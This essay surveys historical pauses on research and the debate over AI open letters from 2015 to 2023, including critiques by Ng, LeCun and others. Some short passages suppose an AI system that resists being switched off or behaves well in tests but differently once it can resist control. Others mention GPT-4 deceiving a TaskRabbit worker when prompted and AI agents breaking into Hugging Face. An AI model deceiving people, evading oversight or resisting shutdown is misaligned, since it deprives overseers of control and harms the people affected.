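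Watson's criticism seems stronger against the rules than against the pause. In 1974 nobody had the data to rule out the danger. The signatories said so, and asked for a delay in only two kinds of experiment while researchers learned more. Their request was proportionate to the evidence at the time, even though most of the fears proved unfounded. The detailed rules of 1976 are harder to defend, since they applied to a far wider range of work and the NIH took about three years to loosen them.

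### The gain-of-function pause

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new abilities, for instance by making a virus spread more easily, to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Leading flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

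In October 2014, after American federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted through the air between mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH exempted several projects and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced expert review of such experiments before funding them.

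This pause lasted more than three years and ended for a different reason from the one in 1974. The government resumed funding because it had a new procedure, though it still didn't know how large the danger was. No experiment on mice could show how likely a modified virus was to escape and start a pandemic. The argument therefore continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension. The earlier pause is probably a closer precedent for AI than the one in 1974, because the greatest fear about AI is also of a rare disaster that nobody can safely test for.

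### Counting false alarms

A few famous cases can't show how often warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The agency's 2001 volume on warnings had covered only those that people had wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

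Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms in health and the environment, most of them from a handful of works by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they used reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then national reviews, and otherwise journal articles. Counting the verdicts in their list of cases gives the following totals.

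| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Critics of regulation had presumably picked their best examples of false alarms, yet these included real hazards: acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with wrongly ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

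That goes further than their evidence allows. Four in 88 is under 5 per cent, but the 88 are regulations that certain critics had attacked, and nobody knows what share of all warnings are false. The critics may also have missed good examples. The rules on recombinant DNA research, an obvious candidate, aren't on the list. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the share would rise to 41 per cent.

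The verdicts are also open to dispute. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a response to an earlier version of the study, praised the idea but objected that the criteria were questionable and that many "highly uncertain risks" had been labelled as real. Some entries support Cox's objections. For example, the list counts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

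The requirement that regulators must have acted is the main difficulty in judging warnings about AI. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count as a false alarm here because no government restricted the vaccine. By the same rule, an open letter on AI that governments ignored couldn't count as one, even if every claim in it were wrong.

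### The epidemic that never came

The four false alarms were food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a disease of maize, and swine flu. Swine flu was the most harmful. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. New strains had always led to major epidemics, and according to two popular theories about the timing of epidemics, one was due. President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

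Ford's decision was a reasonable bet on the figures available at the time. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country 7 billion dollars. Counting only the money, the 135 million dollar programme would have been worth its price if it had reduced the chance of a similar disaster by about two percentage points (135 million divided by 7 billion). Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

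One member of the government's advisory committee on immunisation suggested a milder measure, which was to produce the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control considered it with a few members during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease, but the programme still went ahead.

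Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated. They had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the syndrome was clearly more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid 83 million dollars in compensation. This was a mass vaccination, so it is weak evidence about the consequences of a mistaken pause. But it shows how experts can agree on a drastic measure without properly discussing a less drastic one.

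### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 *Wired* published a call for limits that was much broader than the biologists' letter and covered AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he meant intelligent machines) (Joy, 2000). He argued that, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot might copy itself and spread. He also argued that small groups could build such things with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

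Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, which he thought would be enough for intelligent robots. He also quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy considered defensive technologies and settling other planets, but rejected both. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting humanity's pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 international convention banning them. That example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.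 He did recognise that checking compliance would be difficult and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

Most of the published replies rejected relinquishment, though for different reasons. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, argued that the technologies were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and oversight. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called the proposal unrealistic and Joy ignorant of earlier work. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that the problems were real but thought Joy had left out how society shapes a technology as it develops. Without that context, they wrote, threats loom "out of proportion" and solutions seem to shrink. They gave another version of their reply a less polite title, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom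 Technofuturists*. They also recalled that people in the 1950s had predicted both a nuclear power plant in every home and nuclear apocalypse.

The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reproduces two objections from Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT. He argued that people can hardly judge in advance which technologies to give up when they still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, and that faster chips don't necessarily make machines smarter. The second objection has held up rather badly, since greater computing power turned out to be one of the main ingredients of progress in AI. But some of Joy's forecasts have also held up badly. He thought the breakthrough that would allow molecule-sized machines to build almost anything was "quite likely" within 20 years, and it has not happened.

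Joy reasonably warned that these technologies could be dangerous, but his demand was too vague for anyone to comply with, even if they agreed with him. Unlike Berg's committee, which had named two types of experiment to pause, Joy never specified which research should stop or what would allow it to restart. Governments went on to spend more on nanotechnology.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

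The biologists' experience is a counterexample to the common objection that any restriction on research, including a pause on AI, will spread and become permanent. The 1974 pause was narrow and ended within a year, and the rules that replaced it became looser as evidence came in. It probably helped that the letter stated the purpose of the delay and called for a meeting at which scientists could end it. The flu researchers' pause, however, was announced as 60 days and lasted a year, which is a reason not to take announced end dates too literally.

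It is not clear that AI developers would comply as readily. Recombinant DNA research was a small field in 1974. The signatories included some of the inventors of its methods, and most American researchers depended on the same government funder. They could also make their experiments safer by using weakened bacteria, and then test the danger on mice. These precautions have no obvious equivalent for a superintelligent system, which might behave well in tests but differently once it could resist control.

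Commercial pressure was also much weaker. Berg and colleagues noted that at the time of Asilomar the new techniques had no practical application yet. Scientists who delayed their work lost some time and perhaps priority for a discovery, but no company lost sales. Soon afterwards, in 1976, Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. Joy expected similar commercial pressure on the technologies he feared, because companies were doing almost all of the development, whereas governments had controlled most work on nuclear weapons.

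## 2015 to 2022: a request for research is called alarmist

In January 2015, the signatories of the first open letter on AI called for more research, whereas Bill Joy had urged scientists to give up whole lines of it. A year later, a Washington think tank gave some of the best-known signatories a mock prize for obstructing progress.

### The January letter and its agenda

The letter followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. Just over 70 people had signed it when CSER announced it on 11 January, and the institute now counts 11,251 signatures. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind; Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

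The text is mild. It mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and doesn't use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories proposed no new laws or limits on anyone's work.

Readers who wanted to know what the pitfalls were had to open the attached research agenda. Its first draft was by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey of Oxford, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute. About half of the Future of Life Institute's agenda is about problems that already existed or were close, such as unemployment, privacy and who should pay when a driverless car kills someone. For engineers, it distinguishes four problems:

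- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure the specification is what people actually want. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** enabling people to correct the system once it is running.

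The other half is about the same problems in much more capable systems. It includes the argument from instrumental convergence and a proposal to look for designs that would not resist being switched off. It also cites an earlier panel of AI researchers that was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, but still wanted more research.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified the expense by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Elon Musk's grants totaled 10 million dollars, and the world economy produced roughly 75 trillion dollars in 2015. If a catastrophe would cost one year of world output, the grants only had to reduce its probability by about one in 7.5 million to be worth the money.

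Such a low bar could justify research on almost any imaginable disaster, which should make a reader a little suspicious. The argument also needs some reason to think that the danger is real and that the money would help. The agenda gives a theoretical reason for the danger and lists problems that researchers could start on, which seems enough for a grant of this size.

### What the press made of it

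Musk and Stephen Hawking had already made much more dramatic remarks. In late 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Hawking said it could "spell the end of the human race". When both signed the letter, journalists read these remarks into it. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Gizmodo defended the signatories but wrote that they had warned of an "apocalyptic threat". A World Science Festival film went straight from an open letter on weapons to Hawking's remark and then to Musk's.

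The institute was partly responsible for this, since its famous signatories brought it a lot of publicity. But many other people signed, and some of them disliked the dramatic language. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, was one of the first to sign. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), he complained that talk of an "explosion" wrongly made AI sound like nuclear material that would go off if enough of it came together.

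### A ban on one kind of weapon

The second letter, in July 2015, did ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and he and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by the launch, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Diplomats had met in Geneva that April to discuss such weapons, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter's aim was to "help move the UN talks along".

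The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They also worried that AI weapons would provoke "a major public backlash against AI" and deprive society of its benefits. Critics of the letter also feared a backlash, but they blamed people who talked about the dangers.

The January agenda had listed two open questions about a ban on autonomous weapons: whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough, and whether a ban could be enforced. The July letter settled neither, and its demand depends on an undefined phrase, "meaningful human control". This is a weakness, though perhaps a forgivable one in a letter meant to encourage diplomats who would have to work out the details. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes a letter that 116 technology figures sent to the UN about the same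 weapons in 2017. By the end of 2022, the talks had not produced a ban.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave an annual Luddite Award to whoever had done most to hold back innovation. The name refers to the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early 19th century. According to Fortune (2023), they were skilled users of technology who objected to losing their livelihoods. The 2014 award went to four American states that had stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from opening its own shops.

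Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, had heard the case for safety research in June 2015, when he sat on an ITIF panel with Russell and Nate Soares. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" he said, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. He complained that developers spent billions of dollars a year making AI more capable and very little on making it do what people want. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should start now. But he warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that would halt progress. He also accused some of the panelists of Luddism.

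On 21 December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for that year's award. The first was "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Supporters of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and Noam Chomsky, were a separate nominee. Others included states that had banned red light cameras and a group opposed to genetically modified food. After a month of online voting, ITIF declared the "alarmists" the winners with 27 per cent of the vote. Because the poll was open and voters chose to take part, the result is little evidence of wider opinion.

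ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015). People who wanted to ban autonomous weapons fit that definition, at least for one technology, but people who only wanted safety research did not. Atkinson more or less admitted this when he announced the result, saying that Musk and Hawking were "of course not" Luddites themselves but had encouraged Luddism in others by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination". So he was objecting to their tone and its likely effects, although the award's name implied that they wanted to stop something.

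The press blurred the distinction further. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, treated the signatories of the weapons letter as the winners, although ITIF had listed the ban's supporters separately and they had lost. He also wrote that the weapons letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, but the letter doesn't mention superintelligence.

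*Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, agreed with ITIF that some fears, such as those about vaccines, are exaggerated, but said the honest response to a mistaken worry is to point out the mistake. That seems right, but ITIF also published arguments, and they deserve an answer.

### Atkinson's case and the reply

Atkinson's first claim was that dangerous AI was too far away to worry about. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he allowed that people could debate whether AI would ever be fully autonomous, but wrote that it "should not be debatable" that this was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade".

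His second claim was that frightening stories would reduce funding for the field. Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) reported his suggestion that no legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He thought the only funding left might be for controlling AI, not for building it. He also worried about the benefits people would lose. The following June, ITIF (2016) called AI systems "no different than shovels or tractors" and argued that slower progress in AI would slow income growth and progress in health care.

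Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied within three days, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They first disputed the label, noting that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two letters and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also thought superhuman machines could be a problem. If these people were Luddites, Russell and Tegmark wrote, the word had lost its meaning. They said their aim was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it could continue, by keeping AI beneficial.

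It is odd to call a warning hostile to technology when it has such famous supporters, though their support doesn't make it true. Russell and Tegmark's argument was weaker when they defended both letters at once, because their statement of aims accurately describes the January letter but not the July letter, which was an attempt to stop one use of AI altogether.

On weapons, Atkinson had argued that robots could spare soldiers' lives, and perhaps civilians' lives too if programmed to attack only known enemy fighters. Russell and Tegmark answered that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had not harmed biology, chemistry or American security. This is a good answer to the fear that a ban would damage AI research, but it doesn't address the lives that robots might save. Calling the biological weapons ban "successful" also overlooks the Soviet Union's secret programme.

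Russell and Tegmark's answer on timing was stronger. They said that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers surveyed about superhuman AI gave estimates ranging from "not very far off" to never. Atkinson should have known this, because speakers on ITIF's own panel in June had given estimates from 5 to 150 years. Russell and Tegmark added that the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve, so it made sense to start early even if the solutions weren't needed until much later.

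They also reversed the argument about funding, writing that without safety research, local failures of control could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research down. They gave the example of the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge for a few minutes. They pointed out that investment had grown as the debate about AI risk intensified. Musk and others had just founded OpenAI with a promise of a billion dollars.

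### Did the money dry up?

Investment in AI grew sharply. US private investment reached $67.2 billion in 2023, according to the New Lines Institute. Federal spending on AI research, a better test of Atkinson's worry about legislators, more than tripled between the 2018 and 2023 fiscal years, to $1.8 billion. In ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (2026), Atkinson predicted that AI might go through "a few hiccups" and then grow robustly.

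Atkinson had said only that funding "could potentially" dry up, so these figures don't strictly refute him, and nobody can show how much would have been invested without the warnings. But an effect this hard to see in such rapid growth can't have been large. Fear of AI may even have attracted investment. OpenAI's founders presented the organization as a way to make sure AI would benefit humanity, and it went on to build some of the most capable models in the world.

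His forecast of the technology is harder to judge. Nobody had built a superintelligence within a decade, and an AI that is fully autonomous in his sense may still be far off. But AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than eleven years after he wrote. His mistake was being so certain, which people could have pointed out in 2015.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a more careful case than Atkinson. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In early 2015, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might have to deal with it in hundreds of years, but they couldn't do anything productive about it yet.

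Ng's reasons were technical. Translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". In a later answer, Ng (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A*) added that almost all the economic value of the new methods came from supervised learning, which requires people to label the examples a system learns from. The supply of labelled data therefore limited what these systems could do. He worried much more about unemployment, and thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to waste resources on "a phantom".

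Ng didn't oppose research by other people. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that in March 2016 he had no objection to committees on the question, so long as he didn't have to sit on one. He spoke the day after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, won its first game against one of the world's best players of the board game Go. His position is compatible with almost everything in the January letter.

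The usual answer is that experts are bad at judging how far off a breakthrough is. The January agenda gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the day that newspapers reported the remark. This shows that "we don't know how to build it" can stop being true very quickly, but one example proves little about experts in general, who have also been right to dismiss many things.

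Russell's other answer applies even if Ng was right about the date. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an out-of-office reply, as Time's *Stuart Russell* recounts. If preparing for something takes decades, the fact that it is decades away is no reason to wait. This is less persuasive if the arrival is centuries away, as Ng believed. The disagreement was therefore mostly about timing, and a modest research programme was reasonable for anyone unsure that Ng was right.

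Mars is also a poor comparison because a colony would fill up gradually and visibly, and its inhabitants could respond as it did. If the argument from instrumental convergence is right, an AI system capable enough to resist correction might give much less warning.

Ng's remaining objection was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. But the January agenda suggested several ways to start. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. The papers cited on this method included one from 2000 by Ng and Russell.

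### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a five-day meeting at Asilomar for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. Musk, Russell, Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil were among the speakers on a panel about superintelligence, according to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017). The principles that came out of the meeting went a little further than the 2015 letter. One was to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, since experts did not agree. Another was to put effort into reducing risks in proportion to their expected impact, which is close to the idea behind the home insurance argument.

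The principle on strict controls for systems that improve or copy themselves came closest to limiting AI in general. It applied to systems that didn't yet exist and had no deadline or means of enforcement, so developers could agree to it in 2017 without changing their work.

By then, research on AI safety was becoming respectable. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing books about. Few people still called a request for such research Luddite, and the debate turned to whether anyone should slow AI development.

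### From research to limits

In 2016, ITIF warned of a "tipping point" after which policymakers might "ratchet back the pace of progress". The Future of Life Institute later asked for something like this. It called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 in March 2023, and for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

One reading is that Atkinson was right to fear a slippery slope. The institute used its request for research to raise money, hold conferences and win the support of famous scientists, and later used its standing to ask for limits. It helped to organise the weapons letter only six months after the research letter. CIO's *The Terminator question* reported that, at ITIF's panel in June 2015, Russell already wanted researchers to be able to halt before things got out of hand. Within eight years, Tegmark's institute was asking for the slowdown that he had said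 was not the aim. On this reading, anyone asked to sign a harmless-looking call for research should expect a request for limits to follow.

The other reading is that the institute's view stayed much the same while AI changed. Russell said in 2015 that people should look at where the road was going and steer elsewhere if they didn't like where it ended. Atkinson agreed that if a risk was too high, people should give up the benefit, however important. Ng's criticism of machine translation was fair at the time, but by March 2023 GPT-4 could translate well, write working programs and pass professional exams. It is normal to ask for stronger measures when a danger seems closer, and doing so doesn't show that the earlier request was a pretext.

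The timing favours the second reading. The institute waited eight years to ask for general limits, then did so within weeks of GPT-4's release. A campaign driven mainly by its own momentum would probably have asked sooner. But the first reading is right that Russell and some of his colleagues never ruled out limits, and that people who opposed limits under any circumstances had reason to be wary of them from the start.

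Atkinson's fear was also about governments, but none halted AI research out of fear of superintelligence between 2015 and 2022. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, its stated reasons were chiefly military. Signing the research letter also did not commit anyone to supporting a later pause. LeCun, who signed it in 2015, publicly rejected the call for a pause in 2023.

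## March 2023: the letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause was dated 22 March and became public about a week later. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, as they had in 2015. Yann LeCun refused, although his name appeared on the list for a while. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions several fake signatories, including LeCun and Xi Jinping.

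### What the signatories asked for

The request covered only training, in which a company builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said the call addressed "a very small pool of actors".

The threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vague. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what it meant. The institute answered that training computation is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some limit, but it did not propose a figure. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so its competitors could not have known exactly where the threshold was. A regulator could have solved this by choosing a number, but the signatories wanted companies to stop "immediately", before any regulator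 had done so.

During the six months, AI companies and independent experts were to write and implement a shared set of safety protocols, with outside experts checking compliance. At the same time, developers were to help governments set up new regulators, track powerful systems and large pools of computing power, and watermark AI-generated content. The signatories also wanted rules on who is liable for harm, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said it mainly hoped the competing companies would use the time to coordinate.

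The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles in support of this standard, but they require only that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker requirement. Most people consider the risk of driving a car reasonable, though nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a car journey will be safe. In 2023 nobody knew how to prove that a large language model was safe to that standard either. If the pause was to last until developers met it, "at least 6 months" might have meant many years. The signatories didn't specify whether the pause would end on a date or on a result, or who would decide. Paul Berg's committee had been clearer in 1974, when it asked for a meeting early the next year on how to deal with the hazards.

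The letter does not specify which governments would impose the fallback moratorium, for how long, or how they would check that companies complied.

A footnote in the letter lists human cloning, changes to human DNA that children would inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for a pause. None of these is much like a six-month pause. Many countries have banned human cloning with no end date, and the United States paused funding for gain-of-function research for more than three years. In the FAQ, the institute preferred the example of recombinant DNA research, but wrote as if biologists had halted all of it, when they had deferred only two types of experiment.

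### Claims about GPT-4 and questions about its successors

The signatories made three main claims about the situation in March 2023: that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", that developers were in an "out-of-control race", and that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control what they were building. When they discussed the future, they only asked questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The wording suggests this could happen, but the letter gives no probability or date. Many critics nevertheless treated the questions as forecasts.

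There was good evidence of a race. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) recall in *Why They're Worried* that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that "a race starts today" when he launched a search engine with ChatGPT's technology. Google declared a "Code Red" and set up a faster review process to release AI products sooner.

The claim about understanding was also fair. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had led a study of GPT-4 at Microsoft, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." The claim about control was weaker, because GPT-4 usually did roughly what its users asked. The institute's FAQ gives the example of GPT-4 tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But people had prompted the model to do this, so the example shows how someone could misuse GPT-4, not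 that it resisted control.

The claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive" had the weakest support. The letter cites two papers for it, one by OpenAI and one by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Much of the excitement came from GPT-4's marks in professional exams. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a language model is in the real world. They accused the institute of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps a company by exaggerating how powerful its product is.

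Even if all three claims were true, the signatories still needed to explain why the pause should start at GPT-4, and they did so only briefly. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computation. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." They mentioned the race and the lack of planning, but nothing about GPT-4 that made the next model likely to be dangerous. Their case for stopping at that particular model was therefore much weaker than their case for preparing, which was reasonable.

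### The charge of fearing the wrong things

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whose work the letter cites. It cites 12 books and papers as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. One of the books is by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and another is by Russell, who had advised on the draft. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four experts were concerned that the letter had cited their work.

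Mitchell was one of them. She co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models stitch together plausible text without understanding it. Tegmark told Reuters that a citation only meant the cited researchers endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. That explanation doesn't work for *Stochastic Parrots*, because Mitchell and her co-authors deny that such systems have anything like human intelligence. Another critic, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that existing AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cites, defended the letter, saying it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

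Mitchell and her co-authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They welcomed a few of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They listed harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining more power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products did, and they wanted the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say.

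Their best argument was that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to hold the machine responsible, when a company chose to build and release it. They were also right that the letter overlooks exploited workers and stolen data. But they went too far in claiming that it addresses none of the ongoing harms, since it calls for legal liability and measures against fake media, and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They also attacked the institute for longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority, and linked it to dreams of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. The letter contains none of this, and even someone who cares only about people alive today would have reason to avoid losing control of AI.

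Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the signatories that misinformation, safety and AI's effect on jobs were serious problems. But they argued that the letter presented a speculative version of each and left out the version already hurting people.

| Worry in the letter | Why Kapoor and Narayanan were sceptical | What they worried about more |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flooding the world with propaganda | Spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and people had not made prominent use of existing models for this | People trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool |
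| Automation of all jobs | Good exam results don't show that a model can do a job | Companies using artists' work without payment, and paying workers less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text |
| Loss of control to nonhuman minds | Science fiction had primed people to expect it, and it diverted resources from pressing risks | Hackers tricking AI assistants into leaking private data or shutting down systems |

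They correctly pointed out that pausing new development does nothing about harm from models already in use. The institute responded to this kind of criticism in its FAQ, saying that the two sorts of problem are "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thought the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from enforcing rules "in the here and now". Researchers later tested this claim in an experiment.

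Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that containment may work for nuclear weapons but is poorly suited to language models, which are far cheaper to build and which many people know how to make. A compressed version of a Meta model could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could control all language models, but the proposed pause covered only models larger than GPT-4, which nobody could train on a laptop. Their stronger argument was that developers were making models more useful mainly by connecting them to other software rather than by making them larger, so new dangers could come from applications that a pause on training would not affect.

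### Why Ng and LeCun opposed any pause

Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, discussed the letter with LeCun in an online video in April. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reports that Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also opposed the pause.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he said had made the empire an intellectual backwater. He also thought it was too early to work on the safety of human-level AI, because nobody knew what it would look like, and he likened this to designing seat belts before the invention of the car. He estimated that a person would need 22,000 years to read the text used to train a language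 model, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He thought this showed that the models lacked something essential. He expected later systems to have a different design that would make them easier to control.

The seat belt argument is weak because cars did their damage one crash at a time, which gave engineers decades to improve them, and LeCun assumed that AI would allow the same. His claim that language models couldn't really plan also looks wrong now, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

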